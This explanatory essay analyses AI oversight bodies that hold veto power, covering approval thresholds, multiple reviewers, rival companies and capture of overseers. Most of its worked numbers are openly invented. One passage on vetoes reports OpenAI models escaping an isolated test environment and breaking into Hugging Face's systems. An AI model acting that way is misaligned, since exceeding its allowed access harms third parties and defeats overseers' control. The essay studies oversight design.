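# Giving veto power over AI projects to overseers who are skeptical of them

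## What it means to give a skeptic a veto

Organizations that build or buy artificial intelligence usually have an overseer review a project before it goes ahead. The overseer may be an ethics board, a safety committee or a single executive, as long as it does not run the project itself. The project team is the people who propose the project and want it approved, including the managers who sponsor it. Most overseers can comment, request tests or raise an alarm. A few hold a veto, which is formal power to stop a team from starting a project, continuing it or releasing the result. An organization can give a veto to someone who shares the team's outlook or to a skeptic, meaning an overseer who expects more harm from a project than the team does or who weighs the harm more heavily.

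Suppose a company has trained a new model, most of the test results look good, and the sales staff have a launch date, but one reviewer still has to sign off. This reviewer doubts that a model this capable should exist yet, and can stop the launch by refusing to sign. Companies do sometimes hold a model back. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release its new GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced the concerns to the company's own researchers. In that case, researchers voiced the doubts and the company announced the decision, whereas a veto would let the skeptic decide.

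How much power an overseer has is a separate question from how strongly the overseer disagrees with the team, though people who argue about such arrangements often confuse the two. A mild doubter with the final say can end a project over a detail, which a committed opponent of AI cannot do if their only right is to write a memo.

### How much power the overseer has

Advice is the weakest form of power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that advisers can also publish their view or threaten to resign, and that employees can threaten to leave with them. These actions put pressure on decision-makers, who can still reject the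 advice.

A delaying veto lets the overseer pause a project, but not end it. The pause lasts until a set time has passed or the team has completed a specified test. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the company's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, later said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", according to SecurityWeek. How much weaker this is than a full veto depends on the condition. A delay can last as long as a ban if nobody knows how to meet the condition, or if the overseer alone judges whether the team has met it.

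The next kind of veto is one that a higher body can override. Schuett and colleagues suggest a version in which a company's directors may override its ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. A final veto is one that nobody in the organization can reverse, though probably no veto is ever completely final. An outside board can bind a company by contract, but Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach. A board inside the company is weaker still, since senior management or the directors can disband it. Someone with the power to choose and remove overseers may also lose one decision but get their way on the next by replacing the overseers.

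Which decisions a veto covers matters as much as how binding it is. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company was testing an unreleased model at the time. An overseer who could veto only releases would have had no power to stop the test.

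### How far the overseer disagrees

An overseer can disagree with a project team in different ways, and an example with invented numbers helps to separate them. Suppose a release would bring 10 units of benefit, a serious failure would do 200 units of harm, and the team puts the chance of failure at 2 percent. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 200 = 4 units, which is less than 10, so the team wants to go ahead, as it would at any risk below 5 percent.

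A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. If they privately accept the team's arithmetic, they would have no reason of their own to use a veto. An authentic dissenter argues against a proposal because they believe it is wrong, and can do so on any of three grounds.

One reason an overseer might refuse a project is that they disagree with the team about the facts. An overseer who puts the chance of failure at 8 percent expects 16 units of harm and refuses. The overseer and the team apply the same 5 percent limit and differ only in their estimates, so a test that convinced both that the true figure was 2 percent would end the dispute.

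OpenAI's committee now has a member whose skepticism looks mostly like this. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and then founded a nonprofit in the same field. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. Christiano called the figures subjective and unstable, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It is hard to tell how much Christiano disagrees with the people who build OpenAI's models, because the estimates concern the whole field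 rather than any one release, and Christiano cites OpenAI's chief scientist as sharing some of the worry.

An overseer can also be skeptical because they give harms more weight than the team does. Suppose the overseer accepts the team's 2 percent risk but counts each unit of harm three times. The weighted harm is then 12 units, and the overseer refuses. Confirming the 2 percent wouldn't change the decision, because the overseer already accepts it. The overseer would approve only if evidence showed that the risk was below about 1.7 percent. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) describes a real disagreement over weights at an American drugstore chain. The chain used an AI system to rank neighborhoods by the profit its stores would make there, and managers saw that it would consistently recommend closing stores in areas with large minority and low-income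 populations. The managers accepted that these stores would lose money, but they stepped in because they gave access to medicines more weight than the profit ranking did.

The last ground is opposition to the work itself. A value-opposed overseer objects to the kind of project, regardless of the evidence about a particular project. For example, someone who believes nobody should build AI for weapons will refuse a targeting system even if there is no risk that it will fail.

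A reviewer who doubts that a model should exist yet might think disaster is likely, give heavy weight to avoiding it, or have a settled objection to the model. Real people mix these reasons, and the refusal looks the same in each case, so it is useful to ask what evidence would lead the reviewer to sign.

Overseers can err by approving a project they should have stopped (a false approval) or by stopping one that should have gone ahead (a false block). When the dispute is about facts, both sides can in principle agree afterwards on which error occurred. When it is about how much weight to give possible harm, they may never agree. If the team accepts a risk of up to 5 percent and the overseer accepts only 1.7 percent, refusing a project with a 3 percent risk is a false block by the team's limit and a correct decision by the overseer's. Overseers can also fail more slowly through capture, in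 which they come to serve the interests or share the outlook of those they oversee. Worry about capture is a large part of the appeal of appointing a skeptic.

### Who can block what at the end of 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the broadest blocking power of the bodies below. It took its present form in October 2025, when the company restructured and a new for-profit corporation took over the business, with the nonprofit keeping control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI itself judges whether a model meets that standard, but the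 committee can still block a model that passes.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can stop | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, from its own board | Release of any OpenAI model or system | No override named; the Foundation can change the committee's authority after notice to California's Attorney General |
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | OpenAI, from among its own leaders | Nothing; it recommends safeguards | OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice |
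| Oversight Board, Meta (as of 2023) | Trustees whom Meta appoints; a committee of the board proposes new members | Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram | The decisions bind Meta by contract |

An overseer's power to make binding decisions may cover very little. Schuett and colleagues found in 2023 that Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board that could make binding decisions in practice, and its subject is content moderation. It can overrule Meta about a post, but that power does not extend to whether Meta releases a model.

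The committee at OpenAI has wide powers on paper, but outsiders cannot see exactly how wide. The memorandum promises it an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which a separate contract defines. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its reading of "safety and security". Kolter testified in court that the committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. The veto belongs to the committee as a whole, so Christiano, a skeptic who is one of its members, has much less power than he would if he held a veto himself.

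### The case for and against

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026), which is about the military use of AI research, makes the most direct argument for blocking power. It argues that ethics review is symbolic unless reviewers can refuse a project. According to the paper, universities and companies already produce plenty of knowledge about the risks, in impact assessments and ethics statements, but almost nobody has the authority to act on it. Responsibility is spread across researchers, universities, funders and buyers, so each can point to someone else. Institutions that hold back lose money and influence to those that do not, and the paperwork lets everyone feel they have done their duty.

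A toy model in the paper's appendix quantifies the argument. Each of *n* actors in the chain holds 1/*n* of the responsibility, and the chance that they all coordinate is α^(*n*−1), where α is the chance that each additional actor coordinates. The enforceable part of the responsibility is the product, α^(*n*−1)/*n*. At the paper's default values, six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 13 percent. Competition separately reduces voluntary restraint to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies these two figures by the thoroughness of the ethics review, so even a perfect review prevents only about 2 percent of the harm.

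Adding a veto transforms the result in Sahoo and colleagues' model, but mostly because they assume it will. They set the enforceable share to 100 percent and restraint to whatever level the veto imposes. Their measure of harm also leaves out what is lost when a veto stops good work. The model gives a clear account of why unenforced review might fail, but it provides no evidence that enforced review succeeds. Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real veto decisions.

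Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most at risk from military AI and surveillance to lead the design of governance, with votes equal to those of technical experts and objections that can block a project. They argue that people who live under these systems know things about them that consultation does not convey. Some of these overseers would be value-opposed, and they consider this proper. The veto would apply to transfer and deployment, not to inquiry or publication, and only when a case meets a threshold set in advance, such as credible military integration. Refusals could be appealed, so the veto could be overridden, depending on who hears the appeal.

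Most organizations appoint overseers who share their leaders' goals, which political scientists who study delegation call the ally principle. Leaders cannot check every decision, and an overseer whom nobody is checking will follow their own judgment. The closer that judgment is to the leaders', the closer the outcome is to what the leaders would have chosen with the same information. Leaders can ignore an opponent's advice, but if the opponent has a veto, they lose every project on which the two sides differ.

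Even advocates of strong review tend to follow the principle. Candelon and colleagues, most of them consultants at BCG, want a company's AI review board to have a veto over all of its AI projects. They want an executive to chair the board, ideally the chief risk officer, though they also want a few members known for unconventional views. They say chief executives must make sure the board does not impede innovation, and claim that a stronger board is less likely to become a bottleneck. They give no data for that claim, and a stronger board could plausibly be more likely to become one.

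The losses from a false block also fall on people outside the company. In the earlier example, a release with a 3 percent risk brings 10 units of benefit against 6 of expected harm. An overseer who counts the harm at three times its size blocks the release, and the net benefit of 4 units is lost. If the product is a diagnostic tool, patients bear that loss, though they have no say in whether the tool is released. A veto may also make other people careless. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to assess them.

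Much of the disagreement is about whose goals an overseer is supposed to serve. The ally principle is good advice for leaders who want their own aims carried out. It applies less when the overseer exists to protect outsiders from those leaders, because the overseer then needs distance from them. The distinction is less clear at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, who must consider only the mission of benefiting humanity when they decide on safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Someone who slows a release for the sake of that mission could be the Foundation's ally while opposing the project team. The Foundation gave roughly this reason for choosing Christiano, saying that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge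 prevailing assumptions".

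## Which projects a skeptical overseer lets through

A skeptic with a veto will stop more projects than the project team would like, and some of those will be good ones. Whether the extra refusals are worth it depends on how much harm is done by blocking a good project compared with approving a bad one.

### The approval rule

Call the cost of a false approval *H* and the cost of a false block *B*. An overseer who puts the chance that a project is harmful at *p* expects to lose *p* × *H* by approving it. Blocking it is a mistake only if the project is sound, so the expected loss from blocking is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Approval is the cheaper choice when *p* × *H* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which rearranges to:

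*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The highest risk the overseer should accept depends only on the ratio *H*/*B*. If a false approval is 4 times as bad as a false block, the overseer should approve any project with less than a 20 percent chance of harm. If it is 19 times as bad, the limit is 5 percent. The team in the earlier example accepted any risk below 5 percent, so it was using a ratio of 19. A failed release did 200 units of harm and still brought 10 of benefit, a net loss of 190, while a false block lost 10.

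The same rule covers both an overseer who expects more harm and one who minds harm more. The overseer approves a project when the odds of harm multiplied by *H*/*B* are less than 1, so doubling the odds has the same effect as doubling the ratio. A long run of safe releases should make a skeptic who expected more failures less skeptical, but perhaps slowly, because overseers learn the outcomes only of projects they approve.

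### A worked example with 100 projects

All the numbers in this example are invented. Teams at a company propose 100 projects, of which 10 are harmful and 90 are sound. The overseer cannot tell which are which and relies on a review that marks each project red, amber or green.

| Mark | Harmful projects | Sound projects | Chance that a project with this mark is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 9 | 44% |
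| Amber | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Green | 1 | 63 | 1.6% |

A red mark is a serious warning, though more than half of the red projects are sound. An amber mark gives the overseer no new information, since an amber project has a 10 percent chance of harm, the same as a project that nobody has reviewed.

The table compares four possible overseers who all accept these figures but use different ratios of *H* to *B*. The last two columns give the total loss from each overseer's mistakes, counting the loss from one false block as 1. The "true ratio" is the actual ratio of *H* to *B*, which may differ from the one the overseer uses.

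| Overseer | *H*/*B* | Highest acceptable risk | Blocks | Harmful projects approved | Sound projects blocked | Loss if true ratio is 4 | Loss if true ratio is 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 1 | 50% | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 40 | 190 |
| Moderate | 4 | 20% | Red | 3 | 9 | 21 | 66 |
| Skeptic | 19 | 5% | Red and amber | 1 | 27 | 31 | 46 |
| Opponent | 99 | 1% | Everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

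The moderate does best if the true ratio is 4, and the skeptic does best if it is 19. They disagree only about the 20 amber projects. By blocking those, the skeptic stops 2 more harmful projects and 18 more sound ones, which is worthwhile if a false approval is more than 9 times as bad as a false block. Replacing the skeptic with the opponent would stop 1 more harmful project and 63 more sound ones. The skeptic is therefore the best of the four at any true ratio between 9 and 63. That leaves a lot of room for error, since an overseer who weighs harm three times too heavily still makes the right decisions if the true ratio is 19.

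Leaders who appoint an overseer rarely know the true ratio. In this example, appointing a skeptic when a moderate would have been right adds 10 units of loss, and the opposite mistake adds 20. If the ratio must be either 4 or 19, the skeptic is the better choice if the chance of 19 is above one in three.

The ratio varies widely among AI projects. For a tool that sorts customer complaints, the damage from failure might be a few times the benefit of success. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" from its most capable models as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If a false approval did $200 billion of damage and a false block cost $5 billion, the ratio would be 40 and the limit about 2.4 percent. A company that makes both kinds of product might reasonably want a moderate to review the complaint sorter and a skeptic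 to review its most capable models.

A skeptic's approval is also stronger evidence that a project is harmless. Of the 64 projects the skeptic approves, 1 is harmful, compared with 3 of the moderate's 84. The skeptic's refusals are weaker evidence of harm, because a quarter of the projects the skeptic blocks are harmful, compared with 44 percent of those the moderate blocks. The enthusiast's and the opponent's decisions provide no evidence either way, because each would make the same decision whatever the review found.

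Better evidence could still change the opponent's mind. If a project received green marks in two reviews whose errors were unrelated, its chance of harm would be about 0.2 percent. The opponent would then approve it, but a value-opposed overseer would still refuse it.

The table assumes each overseer's ratio is fixed, but capture would move a skeptic's ratio toward the team's. It also assumes a blocked project is lost for good. If a veto only delayed projects, wrongly blocking a sound one would do less harm because the project would only arrive late.

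### Requiring more than one approval

Managers have usually approved a project before it reaches an overseer with a veto, so the veto adds another check. The standard economic analysis of extra checks, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the American Economic Review in 1986), compares two ways of organizing reviewers who make mistakes. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two reviewers. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can take the project up alone, as when an inventor can go to two firms.

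If each reviewer approves a given kind of project with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, a hierarchy approves it with probability *q*² and a polyarchy with probability *q*(2 − *q*). The hierarchy is less likely to approve any project, good or bad, so it produces fewer false approvals and more false blocks.

A moderate overseer approves 30 percent of harmful projects and 90 percent of sound ones. If two moderates review each project independently and both must approve it, 9 percent of harmful projects and 81 percent of sound ones pass. If either can approve it, the figures are 51 and 99 percent. At a true ratio of 4, requiring both approvals cuts the loss only slightly, from 21 units to 20.7. At a ratio of 19, it cuts the loss from 66 to about 34, compared with 46 for a single skeptic. Two moderates can do better than a skeptic because a second independent review adds information,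 whereas a skeptic applies a stricter standard to the same information.

If the two moderates always reach the same judgment, the gain disappears and harmful projects pass 30 percent of the time, as before. If the second moderate repeats the first one's verdict half the time, the loss at a ratio of 19 is about 50 units, and the skeptic again does better. Reviewers who read the same test report, or learned the job in the same department, probably share many of their errors. A company that cannot get an independent second opinion has more reason to appoint a skeptic.

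Reviewers may also relax when they know that someone else is checking. Sah and Stiglitz found that reviewers who choose their own standards set lower ones in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. This is sensible, because the lower reviewer knows that someone will recheck each approval, and the upper reviewer knows that every project has already passed once. But the fall from 30 to 9 percent depends on neither of them relaxing.

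Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to a committee of any size that approves a project when a set number of members agree. Requiring more votes reduces false approvals and increases false blocks. Giving every member a veto is the extreme case, since it amounts to requiring a unanimous vote. Their formulas can be applied to a committee of three independent moderates:

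| Rule for approval | Harmful projects approved | Sound projects approved | Loss if true ratio is 4 | Loss if true ratio is 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three members | 22% | 97% | 11 | 44 |
| All three members | 2.7% | 73% | 25 | 30 |

With these numbers, individual vetoes are better than a majority vote once the true ratio passes about 11.6. The losses don't include the cost of paying three people to review everything, which Sah and Stiglitz treat as the main reason not to keep adding reviewers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds its veto as a body, and the comparison suggests that letting Christiano or any other member block a release alone would make most sense when the stakes are highest.

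That conclusion assumes that the committee members want the same things, because Sah and Stiglitz deliberately studied people who share objectives and differ only in their judgments. If one member is value-opposed, a committee that requires unanimity will approve nothing, however good the evidence.

### How teams respond to an expected veto

So far the 100 projects have been the same whoever reviews them. In practice, a team that expects a refusal can redesign its project or decide not to propose it.

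Suppose the teams behind the 20 amber projects know that the skeptic will refuse them, and rework them until they earn a green mark. Each redesign adds a quarter as much loss as a false block, or 5 units in total, and nobody can rework the red projects. If the changes make the 2 harmful amber projects sound, the skeptic approves 1 harmful project and blocks 9 sound ones. At a true ratio of 4, the loss is 4 + 9 + 5 = 18 units, less than the moderate's 21. The moderate approves amber projects, so these teams would have had no reason to change them.

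If the teams instead learn to earn a green mark without making their projects safer, the skeptic approves 3 harmful projects, and the loss at a ratio of 19 is 57 + 9 + 5 = 71 units, worse than the moderate's 66. A strict overseer whose test is easy to game can end up approving the same harmful projects as a lenient one, after everyone has spent effort on redesigns.

Other teams will hold proposals back. Sah and Stiglitz point out that when approval is harder to get, an organization has to offer inventors more for each accepted project to keep them working as hard. In the example, a sound project has a 90 percent chance of approval from the moderate and a 70 percent chance from the skeptic, so the reward would have to rise by about 29 percent to keep the expected reward the same.

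A strict overseer discourages harmful projects more than sound ones, provided that teams know which kind they have. A harmful project's chance of approval falls from 30 percent with the moderate to 10 percent with the skeptic. If preparing a proposal costs a fifth of the reward for approval, a team with a harmful project would apply to the moderate but not to the skeptic, while teams with sound projects would apply to either. The skeptic would then receive better proposals. Teams that cannot tell whether their projects are harmful do not sort themselves this way, and a strict overseer may discourage their good and bad proposals equally.

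It is hard to judge an overseer by counting vetoes. An overseer who has never refused anything may approve whatever is submitted, or may be so strict that teams bring only their safest work. Telling the difference would require knowing which projects teams abandoned or changed before the review.

### When a rival builds what one company blocks

A veto binds only one company. Sah and Stiglitz note that in a market economy, when one firm rejects an idea, good or bad, another may take it up. The AI industry is what they call a polyarchy, even if every company in it is a strict hierarchy. If five companies each have a skeptic who independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 percent. With five moderates, who each have a 30 percent chance of approving it, the figure is 83 percent. Independent judgment makes a second reviewer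 useful inside a company, but across companies it gives a harmful project more chances to get through.

Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds a blocked project anyway and does the same harm. Blocking the project then prevents only (1 − *r*) × *H* of harm on average, but the company still gives up all of *B*. If the ratio is 19 and *r* is 75 percent, the effective ratio falls to 4.75. The company's limit rises from 5 percent to about 17 percent, and it does best with an overseer who decides like the moderate.

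An overseer who serves the public can reach a different answer. If rivals would also supply the benefits of the sound projects that the company blocks, the public loses only (1 − *r*) × *B* from a false block. Both losses then shrink by the same proportion, so the veto matters less, but the limit stays at 5 percent and the overseer has no reason to relax the veto.

The argument for relaxing it is stronger if the rival would be more careless, because a block could then increase the total harm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He nevertheless concludes that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Any company can call its rivals careless, so an overseer should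 ask for evidence about who would build the blocked project, how soon and with what safeguards. Even if a rival is certain to build it, a delay of several months may give others time to prepare.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. According to Fortune (2026), experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

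A skeptic who counts all the harm to outsiders faces a somewhat easier problem. For an amber project at a ratio of 19, this skeptic puts the expected harm at 1.9 units and the expected benefit at 0.9. If a rival will release the same thing regardless, holding back gives up the benefit without preventing any harm. But if the rival will hold back too, the skeptic prefers to hold back, since a release would do more harm than good. A company run by skeptics would therefore keep to a shared limit as long as it trusted the others to do the same. The moderate, who puts the expected harm at only 0.4 units, would want to release it in either case.

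In September 2026, OpenAI called on governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when and how AI development should slow or stop. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits until they understand their models' behavior better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that companies would also check each other's safety claims under the plan. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and its latest models below 0.8.

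OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and would loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. Companies can evidently pause alone, at least for a while. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic has also held back, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

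If rivals kept to a shared threshold, *r* would fall for projects beyond it, so each company's veto over those projects would prevent more harm. The threshold would not stop harmful projects that did not reach it. Because perplexity measures capability, an overseer would still need other evidence to estimate the chance of harm.

As Constantin notes, OpenAI's proposal does not specify an initial limit, a penalty for breaking the rules, or who would check compliance. Without reliable checks, an overseer deciding whether to block a model would still have to guess whether a rival was about to build it.

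## Capture: how overseers come to side with those they oversee

An overseer's standards can change after the appointment. Overseers may work beside the same project teams for years, rely on them for information and hope for jobs with them later. A moderate overseer may eventually become an enthusiast. Part of the case for appointing a skeptic is that a skeptic's views would have to shift further for that to happen.

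### What capture costs

In the example with 100 projects, a moderate's mistakes cause a loss of 21 units when the true ratio is 4. If capture turns the moderate into an enthusiast who approves everything, the loss rises to 40. If capture turns a skeptic into a moderate, the skeptic stops blocking the amber projects and the loss falls from 31 to 21, so at this ratio mild capture improves the skeptic's decisions.

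Let *c* be the chance that teams capture the moderate, and suppose at first that they can't capture the skeptic. The moderate's expected cost is 21 + 19*c* and the skeptic's is 31, so the skeptic is the better choice when *c* exceeds 10/19, or about 53 percent. If the skeptic also has a chance *c* of becoming a moderate, the skeptic's expected cost is 31 − 10*c*, and the threshold falls to 10/29, or about 34 percent. But a skeptic who becomes an enthusiast has an expected cost of 40, the same as anyone else who approves everything.

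*Regulatory Capture and Quality* (2016) presents a formal model in which the person appointing an official gains from choosing someone who starts further from the industry than the appointer is. The ally principle recommends choosing someone who shares the appointer's views, but it assumes the official's views won't change.

Suppose that, in the invented example, working with project teams divides any overseer's ratio by 5. A company that wants a final ratio of 4 should then appoint someone who starts at 20, slightly more skeptical than the skeptic in the example. If the company is unsure whether the slide will happen, a ratio of 8 is safer. An overseer at 8 blocks only the red projects and still blocks them after sliding to 1.6, so the cost is 21 either way. A company worried about capture may therefore want someone somewhat more cautious than its leaders, but not necessarily a committed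 skeptic.

### Money and future jobs

An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to keep the client happy. The same is true of a consultant who tests AI systems, or an employee whose bonus depends on the managers who sponsor the projects.

Winning a skeptic's approval takes a larger favor than winning a moderate's, at least for the worst projects. Suppose overseers weigh a favor from the team against the losses they expect from a bad decision. A red project has a 44 percent chance of harm, so a moderate expects to lose 1.75 units by approving it and 0.56 by blocking it. A favor worth about 1.2 units would change the moderate's decision. The skeptic expects to lose 8.3 units by approving the same project, and would need a favor worth almost 7.8. For an amber project, a favor worth 1 unit is enough to win the skeptic's approval. Favors worth 1.2 units per project would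 therefore make the moderate decide as an enthusiast would, and the skeptic as a moderate would.

That assumes the team has to deal with whichever overseer it gets. If the team or its managers choose the overseer, they can decline to renew a skeptic's contract, however strong the skeptic's convictions are.

An overseer who hopes to join the company later likewise has a reason to be lenient now. This incentive doesn't affect a value-opposed overseer who would never work in the industry, but it may affect a skeptic who worries about particular risks, since the companies building the most advanced models also employ many of the people who study those risks. Some skeptics may have the opposite incentive, if they hope to work for a campaign group that would admire a long record of refusals.

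### Information from the project team

Overseers can also make bad decisions without changing their views, if the people who supply their evidence are captured. Suppose the teams pressure the testers in the example into marking all 16 red projects green. The moderate now approves everything, for a loss of 40. A skeptic who trusts the marks approves 8 harmful projects and blocks 18 sound ones, for a loss of 50, which is worse than having no overseer.

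A skeptic who recognizes that the marks are unreliable does even worse at this ratio. With the red projects mixed in, a project marked green has a 10 percent chance of harm, so the skeptic blocks all 100 projects, for a loss of 90. If the true ratio is 19, recognizing the problem helps, because blocking everything still loses 90 while trusting the marks loses 170. Honest tests would still be far better, reducing the loss to 46.

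Reviewers of AI companies often face this problem. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees and that the report did not adequately support it. An outside reviewer can notice that evidence is thin but may still depend on the company for better evidence.

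### Shared social identity

People tend to trust colleagues who share their background and professional language. An overseer may therefore come to see a project team as sensible people doing their best, and critics as people who don't understand the work, even if no one offers the overseer anything.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, partly because its staff are close to people at AI companies. The essay cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research center that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The disclosure supports the claim that the two groups are close, but it does not show that this has changed METR's judgments.

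Skepticism only partly protects overseers from capture, because they can disagree with developers about risk and still belong to their social circle. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, publicly argues that AI companies should slow down, so a reviewer worried about AI would not feel out of place there. Sahoo and colleagues favor overseers from communities at risk from military AI and surveillance, who would be more socially distant from developers. But those without technical training would depend more on the project team to explain the evidence.

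### Fear of complaints

Overseers may also be lenient because refusals cause trouble. Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) models this, and the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarizes the model and the evidence. In the model, a regulator uses an imperfect test to decide whether to be tough or generous with a firm. The regulator wants to make the right decision, but also to look competent to an evaluator, such as a manager, a politician or a future employer.

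The firm can "squawk" by complaining, going to the press or sending in its lawyers. It does best by squawking about every tough decision that hurts it and keeping quiet about generous ones. Less able regulators know that their tests are less accurate and that a complaint may expose a mistake, so they lean toward generosity. More able regulators are more willing to be tough, because a tough decision that turns out to be right is the best proof of their ability. Both become more generous the more they care about their reputation.

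Leaver tested the model on American state electricity regulators. Under the model, commissioners with short terms should worry more about their reputations and so open fewer formal reviews of the rates that companies charge. In states that shortened terms during the 1980s, the share of companies facing a review fell from about 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it fell from about 57 to 25 percent. Leaver estimated that shorter terms reduced reviews by about 26 percentage points, an estimate statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

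Leaver compared this with a model in which firms do favors for commissioners in return for generous treatment. In that model, longer terms make cozy relationships easier to build, so reviews should become rarer. The data showed the opposite, and Leaver considered it fair to reject that version of capture in this setting. But Leaver was less sure that fear of complaints was the cause, since new commissioners might also open fewer reviews while they learn the job. The Cicero Institute adds that the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate in practice. Large firms can complain the loudest and offer the best jobs, and the firm itself may be the evaluator whose opinion matters.

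Because a skeptic cares more than a moderate about preventing harm, they should be less willing to make a wrong decision to protect their reputation. But the skeptic in the example blocks 27 sound projects and the moderate blocks 9, so the skeptic gives teams three times as many legitimate grievances. Teams also complain as soon as an overseer stops their project, whereas the harm from a false approval may take years to appear. Leaver's results suggest that secure terms and technical ability would help a skeptic withstand the complaints.

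### What the Gujarat experiment changed

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

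The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when the true figure was about 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a standard. Plants in the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution levels, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

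Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But it is fairly clear that the improvement had little to do with the auditors' opinions, and it did not require recruiting auditors who disliked factories. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied.

In the 100-project example, assigning and paying overseers independently could remove the reason for appointing a skeptic. Suppose the true ratio is 4 and a moderate has a 60 percent chance of capture. The moderate's expected loss is then 32.4 units, slightly more than the skeptic's 31. If independent assignment and payment cut the chance of capture by 80 percent, to 12 percent, the moderate's expected loss falls to about 23.3, and the company should choose the moderate. If the true ratio is 19, the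 company should still choose the skeptic, because even a moderate with no chance of capture has an expected loss of 66 units, compared with the skeptic's 46.

The experiment also had an advantage that AI overseers often lack, since a technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney but nobody can measure the chance that a new model will escape human control in the same way. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Independence should make people more honest about what they have measured, but a skeptic and an honest moderate could still disagree when the measurements leave a wide range of possible risks. The decision then depends more on the overseer's own estimate and on how heavily the overseer weighs harm.

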